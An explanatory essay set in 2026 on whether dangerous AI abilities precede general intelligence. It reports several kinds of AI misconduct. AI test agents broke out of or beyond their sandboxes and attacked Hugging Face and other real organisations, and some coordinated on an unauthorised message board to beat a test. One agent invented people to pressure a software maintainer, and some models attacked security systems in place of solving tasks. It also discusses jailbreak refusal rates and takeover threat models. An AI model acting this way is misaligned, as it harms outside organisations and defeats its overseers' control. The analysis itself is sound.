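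The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay the $1 million it offers for a solution. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The delay is due more to these rules, which predate this kind of AI, than to the proof itself.

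### What the Riemann proof shows about generality

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Even if he is right, this is a claim about performance in one field, and a problem can be extremely hard for people yet suit a machine unusually well. Mathematics checked by Lean is a closed setting where a model can make thousands of mistakes with little consequence, whereas a doctor or a diplomat has no such checker.

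The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against the idea that AI succeeds only on problems much like those it has already seen, because there was no accepted proof to memorise. Claude is also a general-purpose model, unlike AlphaGo, so the result suggests that a system can reach great depth in one field without being built only for that field. But outsiders can't test whether this unreleased version of Claude is as capable in other fields.

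Claude also had expert help from Alpöge, who chose to adapt a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Stepanov's method used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he hasn't mastered some of them. It is unknown whether Claude would have found the approach by itself.

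The Week quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng comparing the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is a fine achievement but isn't mountaineering. Her objection is reasonable if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but it matters less for judging what AI can accomplish, because the proof still establishes the result.

Genewein and colleagues regard automated theorem proving so far as mostly exploration within concepts that people supplied, which is less than inventing a new way of thinking. If mathematicians find an important new concept in the parts of the proof that Claude worked out, that would be evidence against the abstraction barrier. The barrier could still be real if they find a very long and clever use of known ideas instead.

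## The case that serious risk does not wait for general intelligence

On this view, the distance to general intelligence is a poor guide to near-term danger, because particular dangerous abilities can arrive first. An AI agent could be mediocre at most things and still be excellent at attacking computers. If it broke into a company's database, whether Claude can invent a new mathematical concept would matter little to the company.

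People who disagree about how far away AGI is can both accept this. A sceptic may think it is fifty years away and still want AI companies to keep their agents out of other people's computers.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers have built this idea into their safety policies through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. Developers set separate thresholds for different dangers, so a model can cross one while remaining well below another.

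OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and "Critical" is its term for the level that GPT-6 Astra reached in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
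- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition requires the model to do anything outside cybersecurity. A model could meet both and still misread an analog clock.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. These results are impressive, but they cover only one browser and one operating system, and the first condition requires "many" critical systems. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement that the evidence meets that condition. The company may gain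 some publicity from calling its product dangerous, but it also delayed parts of the product's development and release.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A "Critical" model can be released, but OpenAI must decide that its safeguards are good enough. One safeguard is training the model to refuse. When tested with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals, so a good deal depends on the other safeguards, which include automatic filters and limits on who can use the most advanced features.

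Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that a model now reaches it by being able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. The older wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams that already had experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that greatly sped up a competent team without replacing its best specialist might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

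Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. The model's abilities are very uneven. Anthropic assesses that it is not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, yet thinks it needs protections against people who want to make weapons. Anthropic also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gives it the same protections.

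A model that falls short of a risk threshold can still be dangerous. Anthropic's system card (its published report on a model's abilities and risks) for *Claude Fable 5* also covers the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence and noted how much it depended on labour-intensive tests with human participants or assessors. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

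All these models are general-purpose, and their skill at attacking computers probably owes a lot to the programming and reasoning abilities that also make them useful. So the thresholds support only the claim that a model can become dangerous before it is fully general, not that it can do so without any breadth of ability. How long before AGI this can happen depends on how AGI is defined.

### Test agents that reached real systems

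In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each disclosed that AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had acted against real organisations.

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the computers that run part of its service and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

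Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that they were its own, and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what they had done on both companies' networks. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' behaviour. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board as they looked for ways to beat the test.

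The damage may have been wider than Hugging Face reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents had also reached other outside systems, and that it had missed several warning signs beforehand. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the independent review covered only 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things after the reports came out in August.

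OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had broken into real systems in six of them. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. In four runs it took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and gave it a security company's credentials. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic had told all three models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the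 outside firm that ran the tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered its own case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

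Anthropic and AISI were investigating their own mistakes, and both said they were arranging for METR to review what had happened. The disclosures were embarrassing, so neither had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

The figures are a poor guide to how often agents behave like this. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, while AISI's ten are about one in twelve. Mythos 5 alone took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs at AISI. But AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

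### What the incidents mean for the comparison with games

A cybersecurity challenge of this kind is a game in which someone invents a company, builds a network for it and hides secret information for the player to find. These agents only had to win inside an artificial setting, so if the comparison with game worlds were a good guide to danger, they should have been among the safest AI agents.

An AI system under test is confined by the software and network around it, which people can misconfigure, and not by the artificiality of the test. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that no one had meant to leave open, and AISI's agents through one that AISI had opened on purpose. OpenAI's agents had to break out. These differences had nothing to do with how realistic the tests were. Anthropic's models could mistake real companies for part of the test, partly because good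 security tests include realistic details.

In 2020, the worry about simulation was that agents would fail when they moved to the real world. Here the agents' skills carried over well enough to get them into real companies. This counts against the third premise of the closed-settings argument, that skill in closed settings doesn't transfer to open ones. But this is only one field, and a favourable one, because a simulated computer network runs much the same software as a real one, whereas a simulated kitchen only imitates physical objects. Anthropic also reports that its models used basic techniques against weak defences, so these cases are poor evidence of what the models could do against a well-protected target.

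### A trial in a biology laboratory

A model can show alarming knowledge on a test and still be much less useful to the person asking it for help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

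One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the developers' safety filters switched off. Nobody gave either group a protocol, showed them how the equipment worked or told them which materials to choose.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. With only nine successes in total, the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect.

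On other measures, AI may have helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence the estimate was 1.32 times, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6 percent to about 8.7 percent. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

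The participants' experience with the models helps explain why the effect was not larger. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it helped.

This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It is also relevant to CB-1, because most of the participants were studying science or technology and so weren't far from the people the threshold describes. Anthropic's decision to treat a model as CB-1 is a precaution and doesn't measure how much help real people would get from it.

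But the models are now more than a year old, and the trial doesn't show how the same beginners would do with Opus 5. Working alone for eight weeks in an unfamiliar laboratory is also harder than what some real attackers would face, since they might have colleagues or more time. The trial has almost no bearing on CB-2, where the concern is what AI could do for a team that already has experts.

### AI as normal technology

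If a model's abilities don't translate directly into harm, perhaps people should pay less attention to abilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), gives the best-known version of this argument. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being anything like a separate species. They offer the phrase "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

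Their reasoning depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same project, Narayanan separates new methods from the products people build with them, and both from the long process of adopting those products and adapting to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and thinks testing a model can't show whether a product will be useful. According to a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conclude that AI's effect on society depends more on deployment, and the obstacles to it, than on raw capability.

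The same reasoning applies to harms as well as benefits. A model that can find flaws in an operating system does nothing until someone runs it and connects it to other systems. Whoever decides which accounts it can open and which actions need a person's approval has a lot of control over what it can damage.

An agent with the wrong permissions can do harm even if it has very little ability. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended AI, describes an agent that was working through someone's email. The user had told it to ask before acting, but during the long task the software dropped that instruction from the agent's memory. The agent began deleting the inbox while the user tried and failed to stop it remotely.

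Permissions explain much of what happened in the 2026 incidents too. Anthropic describes its own case as closer to an operational failure than a failure to align the model with human intentions. It thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the legal scholar Kate Klonick argues that the Hugging Face breach did not show AI going rogue, and that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies. David Hoffman of Duke University also blames a failure of governance and wants outside oversight of tests like OpenAI's (Cahoon and Sparacino, *AI Governance*, 2026).

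Permissions are therefore a better guide to near-term danger than the distance to AGI. But the more capable an agent is, the less its reach depends on what its operators meant to allow. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, and they got out by exploiting a flaw that nobody had known about.

A model's behaviour also matters, even when its permissions stay the same. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and kept attacking, whereas Anthropic's newer research model stopped. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests that gave models a very hard problem and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra, the more capable model, never did. OpenAI was testing its own models and designed the tests with a known failure in mind. Still, the results suggest that training can make a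 more capable model safer in at least one respect.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give society time, but it offers less protection against this kind of harm than against sudden unemployment, for example. Hugging Face didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break in. Some of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so part of the harm came before the public could adopt it. AISI similarly concludes that harm can come from capable agents inside a laboratory as well as from people misusing a product.

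Tighter permissions also have a drawback, because a rule that keeps dangerous abilities from attackers may keep them from the victim too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating a break-in from committing one. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

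### Lasting loss of control

People can, with effort, stop the kinds of harm described so far. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines, and AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alert. Many people who fear superintelligence have something worse in mind. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the broadcaster TVW that building superintelligent AI with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong".

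Permanent loss of human control seems to require broad strategic ability. An AI system would have to keep its power while governments, companies and data centre operators tried to take it back. It would also have to spend a long time, perhaps years, securing computing power and anticipating opponents who had noticed what it was doing. Skill at breaking into computers would help, but it would be far from enough. If this is right, the distance to general intelligence is a reasonable guide to the worst danger, and the argument that particular abilities can pose serious risks on their own applies only to lesser dangers.

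The incidents are consistent with this objection. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents at Hugging Face were trying to beat a test, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. LeCun considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. According to TVW, he thinks the biggest danger is that a few people or companies will control the AI through which everyone gets information. That danger doesn't require AGI either, which he thinks is far off.

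Cotra found the attack much more alarming. Compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, she wrote, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, by way of a takeover of the AI company itself. This is her personal impression, and the remaining half could be far harder than the first. But her argument exposes a weak point in the objection, because an AI system wouldn't have to seize power that people had already handed to it. If a company lets agents run its security and build its next models, those agents need much less strategic skill to end up in control than they would starting from outside. The necessary range of skills could also be spread over a group of agents, none of which has them all. The objection therefore weakens as people delegate more of the important decisions to AI.

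Some kinds of harm thus require much broader ability from AI than others. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Kind of harm | What the AI must be able to do | Breadth needed | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage by an agent with too much access | Use ordinary software, unreliably | Very low | An agent deleted a user's email, according to Sheth and colleagues |
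| A few owners controlling what people read and see | Answer questions well enough for most people to depend on it | Low to moderate; depends mostly on who owns the AI | A concern of LeCun's, with no direct measurement here |
| Breaking into computer systems | Find and exploit weaknesses over many steps | Moderate, mostly within one field | Real break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's review |
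| Deceiving people to gain access | Write convincingly and keep up a false identity | Moderate | One agent tried it on a software maintainer and failed, according to AISI |
| Helping novices make known biological weapons | Give correct, practical advice to someone who does the laboratory work | Moderate, within one field | Anthropic treats recent models as CB-1; Hong and colleagues found no significant effect with models from mid-2025 |
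| Developing novel biological or chemical weapons | Replace world-leading specialists from start to finish | Great depth across several related fields | Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, with less confidence than for earlier models |
| Lasting loss of human control | Gain and keep power against organised opposition | Very high, but lower if people have already delegated important decisions | No case so far; Cotra regards the Hugging Face attack as a large step towards it |

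## What AI-generated game worlds show about intelligence

People interpret AI-generated game worlds in at least three ways. Some take the worlds as evidence that AI is capable only inside toy settings of its own making. Others hope agents can practise in an endless supply of new worlds until their skills become general. Still others think making a good game takes intelligence, so an AI that made one would have passed a kind of test.

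The claim that AI is limited to game levels is out of date, because AI systems now prove theorems and break into companies' computers. It also rests on the mistaken assumption that how a setting looks shows how much can happen in it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that an environment's openness depends on what actions in it can affect, not on rich graphics. A short command to a bank's software can change a real account, while a generated landscape that looks endless may be running in a simulator that anyone can reset.

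Zhu and Cai also distinguish agents from world models, which learn to predict what comes next in an environment after an action and so can serve as playable simulations. A world model can help train an agent without having goals of its own. The quality of a generated world is therefore weak evidence about how capable AI agents are.

Whether generated worlds can train general agents, and whether making them takes intelligence, are harder questions. The answers depend on how the generators work.

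### Levels from rules

Game programmers have used rules to generate levels since at least *Rogue*, a 1980 dungeon game. A simple generator divides the map into rectangles, puts a room in each, joins neighbouring rooms with corridors, and scatters monsters and treasure. It can then search for a path from the entrance to the exit and start again if there isn't one.

A rule-based dungeon generator uses random numbers to make every dungeon different, but the programmer decides what a dungeon can contain. If nobody wrote a rule for bridges, the generator could produce a billion dungeons without one. It also doesn't learn from players. Producing a huge number of levels therefore doesn't show that the generator is intelligent, and an agent trained on them would keep meeting the same few kinds of problem.

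### POET

In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley published POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which changes its levels as its agents improve. Each level is a two-dimensional obstacle course with stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground, described by a handful of numbers. POET pairs each course with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. It starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

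1. **Training.** Each walker practises on its own course. The algorithm tries small random changes to the network and moves it in the direction of those that score well.
2. **Mutation.** Once a walker does well enough, POET copies its course and changes the numbers slightly, perhaps making a gap wider or a stump taller.
3. **Filtering.** POET tests walkers on the new course and throws it away if the score is too low or too high. A hopeless course gives a walker nothing to build on, and an easy one gives it nothing to learn. Among the courses that remain, POET favours those least like the ones it has already produced.
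4. **Transfer.** POET regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visiting walker beats the resident, it takes over the course.

Transfer is the least obvious step. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move forward without standing up fully. A copy on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the original. More practice on flat ground might never have produced that improvement, because crouching already worked well enough there.

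New walkers failed when trained directly on some of the hardest courses that POET had solved. Walkers trained on a planned series of courses, each a little closer to the target than the last, also failed on the hardest targets. This is evidence that generated environments can teach an agent something it wouldn't learn by practising only the final task.

POET's walkers still learned only how to cross bumpy ground. POET built every course from the same few kinds of obstacle, so mutation could never produce a locked door or a second walker to cooperate with.

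### Worlds predicted from video

Google DeepMind's Genie models learn what worlds look like from video, so nobody has to list the obstacles. The first model, which Jake Bruce and colleagues described in 2024, has three parts.

One network compresses the video by turning each frame into a grid of tokens drawn from a fixed dictionary of visual patterns. The rest of the system can then work with a few hundred tokens instead of every pixel.

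Videos of people playing games don't usually record which buttons they pressed, so Genie uses a second network to infer the actions from the frames. This network compares the frames so far with the next one and reduces the change to one of eight codes. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct the next frame from only the earlier frames and that code. Nobody labels the codes, but because there are so few, training pushes them to represent the most important changes, such as moving left or jumping.

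The third network predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens so far and an action code. During play, the player chooses the code, the network produces a frame, and the process repeats with that frame added to the history.

The first Genie learned from about 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games and produced roughly one frame a second. Genie 2 moved to three dimensions, but *Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions as having short memories and becoming unstable over long runs.

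Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, was a large improvement. A person can describe a place in text and then walk around in it. According to the announcement, the model generates worlds at 24 frames a second in 720p and keeps them consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. Google DeepMind hasn't published the details of how it trained the model, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the design keep the worlds consistent.

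Genie models are relevant to LeCun's argument because they predict the results of actions, at least in pictures. The quality of those predictions therefore matters. If a wall stops a player only some of the time, the model has learned more about how walls look than about what they do.

### A smooth picture without a lasting world

An ordinary game engine keeps a record of the world, called the state, which includes the position of every wall and monster and whether each door is open. If sₜ is the state at time t and aₜ is the player's action, the engine first computes the new state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and then draws it. The picture can leave things out without affecting the game, because the engine never uses it to work out what happens next.

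A model that relies only on video has no such record. It draws the next frame, xₜ₊₁, from a probability distribution that depends on the last L frames and the action:

p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋L₊₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

Suppose a model remembers only the last L frames, and a player opens a chest, leaves the room and comes back more than L frames later. If none of the remembered frames shows the chest or anything that depends on it, the model's input is the same whether or not the player opened it, so the chance of seeing an open chest is also the same. At 24 frames a second, even a memory of 1,440 frames covers only one minute of play.

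The picture can look perfectly smooth throughout even if the world does not last, because smoothness only requires each frame to agree with the ones just before it. For the world to last, frames that may be minutes apart must also agree.

Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, measured the extent of this problem in current world models. They ran twelve models, including Genie 3, on 1,006 cases lasting up to a minute. To test memory, they gave a model a series of key presses and then the opposite presses in reverse order, which should make the camera retrace its path. They reconstructed the scene as a cloud of 3D points, once from the outward journey and once from the return.

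The scoring has to allow for noise, because two reconstructions of the same room never match exactly. Let δ be the average distance from a point in the outward cloud to the nearest point in the return cloud, and let σ be the same distance measured between two random halves of the outward cloud. The retention score is R = min(1, σ/δ), which falls when part of the original scene has disappeared. A second score, A, is calculated the same way with the two clouds swapped, and falls when the return journey contains new things. The final score is 2RA/(R + A). If everything reappeared along with a large new tower, R might be 0.9 and A 0.3, giving a final score of 0.45, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary average of R and A.

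The table gives scores out of 100 for first-person views. The memory score compares distances, so a score of 41 doesn't mean that a model remembered 41 percent of the scene.

| Measure | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, average of twelve models | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 |
| Memory, Genie 3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| Memory, Matrix-Game 3.0 | 73.0 | 59.8 | 29.9 |
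| Following the player's commands, average of twelve models | 82.6 | 83.8 | 79.6 |

The models' memory gets much worse within a minute, while their response to commands hardly changes. This is expected of models that depend on recent frames, since moving left when the player presses "left" takes almost no memory. Genie 3 had the best memory on the longest runs, but even its memory was imperfect within the one minute it should cover.

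Genie 3 also had the highest overall first-person score, 70.3, though two other models came within two points. In third-person views it scored lower than Alibaba's Happy Oyster. Several Alibaba employees also worked on the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. It is not a reason to doubt the fall in memory, which affected all twelve models.

The models differed most on simple mechanics, such as whether walls block the player. In first-person views, Genie 3 scored 61.5 and Happy Oyster 45.5, while none of the ten publicly released models reached 8. Genie 3 let the player pass through walls less often when the view showed a held object, such as a cup or a weapon. Xu and colleagues suggest that even the best models may rely partly on visual patterns in their training data. Perhaps videos with a visible weapon mostly come from games where walls are solid, while those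 without one include more footage from free-flying cameras.

The benchmark mainly covers moving and looking around, relies on other AI models for some of the judging, and uses runs too short to check whether Genie 3 stays consistent for several minutes.

### Two attempts at a longer memory

Matrix-Game 3.0, a model from the Chinese company Skywork AI, stores earlier frames. It uses the camera's position to find old frames that show the same place, then feeds them to the network along with the recent ones. During training, Wang and colleagues also corrupted the recent frames with the kinds of error the model makes, so it would learn to recover from them.

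The Matrix-Game 3.0 paper reports up to 40 frames a second at 720p and stable memory over minute-long sequences. In an independent test by Xu and colleagues, the model's memory score fell further between short and long runs than any other model's. They also measured only 5.3 frames a second on a single Nvidia H20 chip, so the higher speed must depend heavily on hardware and settings. Even perfect retrieval would leave a gap, because an old frame can't show what has happened in a room since.

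*PlayGen2* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead gave its model an explicit world state, as a game engine has, but trained neural networks to update it. The test case was the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. At each step the model reads the block of space around the player from a stored 3D map. It fills in any part of the block that is still unknown, adds newly discovered monsters and objects, and predicts where everything will move next. A separate network then draws the picture. The drawings never feed back into the prediction of the world, so a badly drawn wall doesn't become a hole in the map.

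PlayGen2 trained on about 500 hours of automated play on a single map and then ran for ten simulated minutes at a time. In these runs, 5 to 7 percent of the player's landings and encounters with obstacles ended with the player badly stuck inside something solid. The rate was about the same on seven maps that the model hadn't trained on. PlayGen, an older model that predicts from frames alone, drew slightly better pictures than PlayGen2 after one minute but much worse ones after five. PlayGen's error, on a standard measure of how far a picture differs from the real game's, rose from 0.38 to 0.69, while PlayGen2's rose from 0.41 to 0.42.

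Monsters in PlayGen2 can also keep moving while the player looks the other way, so they can come up from behind. They do this only in the block around the player. More distant monsters stay in the model's memory but don't move.

PlayGen2 keeps a much better record of its world than Genie 3 does, but it covers a much smaller kind of world. Genie 3 can produce a street or a forest on request, but doesn't retain all of it. PlayGen2 draws frames of 160 by 120 pixels, and only five to seven of them a second on a laptop. Its training data included the exact position and type of everything in the game, which *Doom*'s engine can supply but ordinary internet video can't. As of late 2026, no tested system combined Genie 3's range with a world that lasts.

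### Games written as code

A language model can avoid most of the memory problem by writing the game as a program. A door the player opens then stays open because a variable is set to "open" and keeps that value until something changes it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a fast-growing group of systems from 2026 that work this way. In some, including *Code World Model* and *Programmable World Model*, AI agents write software that maintains the world and decides what each action does, while a video model supplies only the graphics. Others, such as *Magpie* and *Matrix-Game 4.0*, connect a running game to a neural network that draws it. *AgentGarten* uses such worlds to train agents. OMNI-EPIC was producing training worlds as code as early as 2024.

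Writing a game takes a very different ability from predicting video. It relies on programming, which language models are already good at, and a model could write a consistent 3D maze without being able to work out what the maze looks like from inside. So Genie 3's limited memory shows a weakness of one method, not that AI in general can't produce lasting worlds.

Tracking the game world in code has limits, because the program tracks only what a person or an AI included in it. If the video model adds a painting to a wall and the program has no record of it, the painting may be different the next time the player looks. A consistent game can also still be dull or impossible to finish.

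### An agent that practised in generated worlds

Google DeepMind has tested whether an agent can learn in Genie 3's worlds and then use what it learned elsewhere. The agent, SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), is a version of the company's Gemini model that sees a game's screen and produces key presses and mouse movements. It learned to do this mostly from recordings of people playing.

That extra training made a large difference. Without it, the small Gemini model on which SIMA 2 is based succeeded only 3.2 percent of the time on the SIMA Team's automatically scored tasks in ten virtual worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0 percent. Their earlier training on text and pictures had taught the models very little about how to act in a 3D world.

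The SIMA Team divided a set of Genie 3 environments into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding things, such as a lollipop in a candy store. SIMA 2 attempted the urban tasks, and a separate Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The team then trained SIMA 2 on these scored attempts, without new human demonstrations.

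SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the natural ones, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had never practised in a natural scene. This supports the idea of generated worlds as a training ground, because the agent had evidently learned more than the layout of particular streets.

This transfer is modest, though, because both sets of worlds came from the same generator and used the same controls, and going to a mushroom is a lot like going to a lollipop. The SIMA Team calls the experiment preliminary. The grading is also a problem. If a Gemini model scores both the practice and the test, the agent may partly learn to produce videos that Gemini scores highly, whether or not it completes the task. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of examples, which reduces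 this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A better check comes from *ASKA*, an ordinary commercial game about Viking villagers that was not in SIMA 2's original training. The agent practised there on tasks that Gemini set and scored. People then directed it through the early stages of the game, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. Whether it built a shelter is a matter of fact, so this result depends much less on Gemini's scoring.

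The comparison with people also comes from ordinary games, because the SIMA Team didn't compare SIMA 2 with human players in the Genie 3 worlds. It recruited people who played video games but had never tried *ASKA* or *Minecraft*. On their first attempts, they succeeded at roughly 32 percent of 25 *ASKA* tasks and 19 percent of 16 *Minecraft* tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player in these games, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the numbers. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

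The comparison counted only first attempts because, within two or three tasks, the human players had learned the game too well to count as beginners. SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of training to improve. On a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks, its average score eventually passed that of people with hours of experience, again with Gemini as the judge. The agent can therefore reach a human level on tasks like these, but it learns much less efficiently than people do.

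After the action training, SIMA 2 scored about 15 percent lower than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics and about 20 percent lower on hard science questions. The SIMA Team regards this as a minor loss, and other agents of this kind have lost far more. Still, the loss is awkward for a method that is supposed to lead to more general AI. It is also unclear whether skills learned in game worlds would help a robot in a real house, and robots still do poorly at long household chores.

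### Clune's route to general AI

The most ambitious argument for generated worlds comes from Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), short for "AI-generating algorithms". Clune contrasts two ways of building general AI, roughly meaning AI at least as smart as people. In the manual approach, researchers discover the necessary parts one by one and then have to combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine. In Clune's alternative, an algorithm learns as much of this as possible by itself. The algorithm would have to find good network designs, find good ways of learning, and generate environments that teach the right skills.

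Clune expects learned methods to replace hand-designed ones in AI research itself, partly because this has already happened in image recognition. Researchers spent decades writing rules for recognising objects, but from about 2012 networks that learned everything from data did better. His other reason is that evolution has already done something like this once, by producing the human mind.

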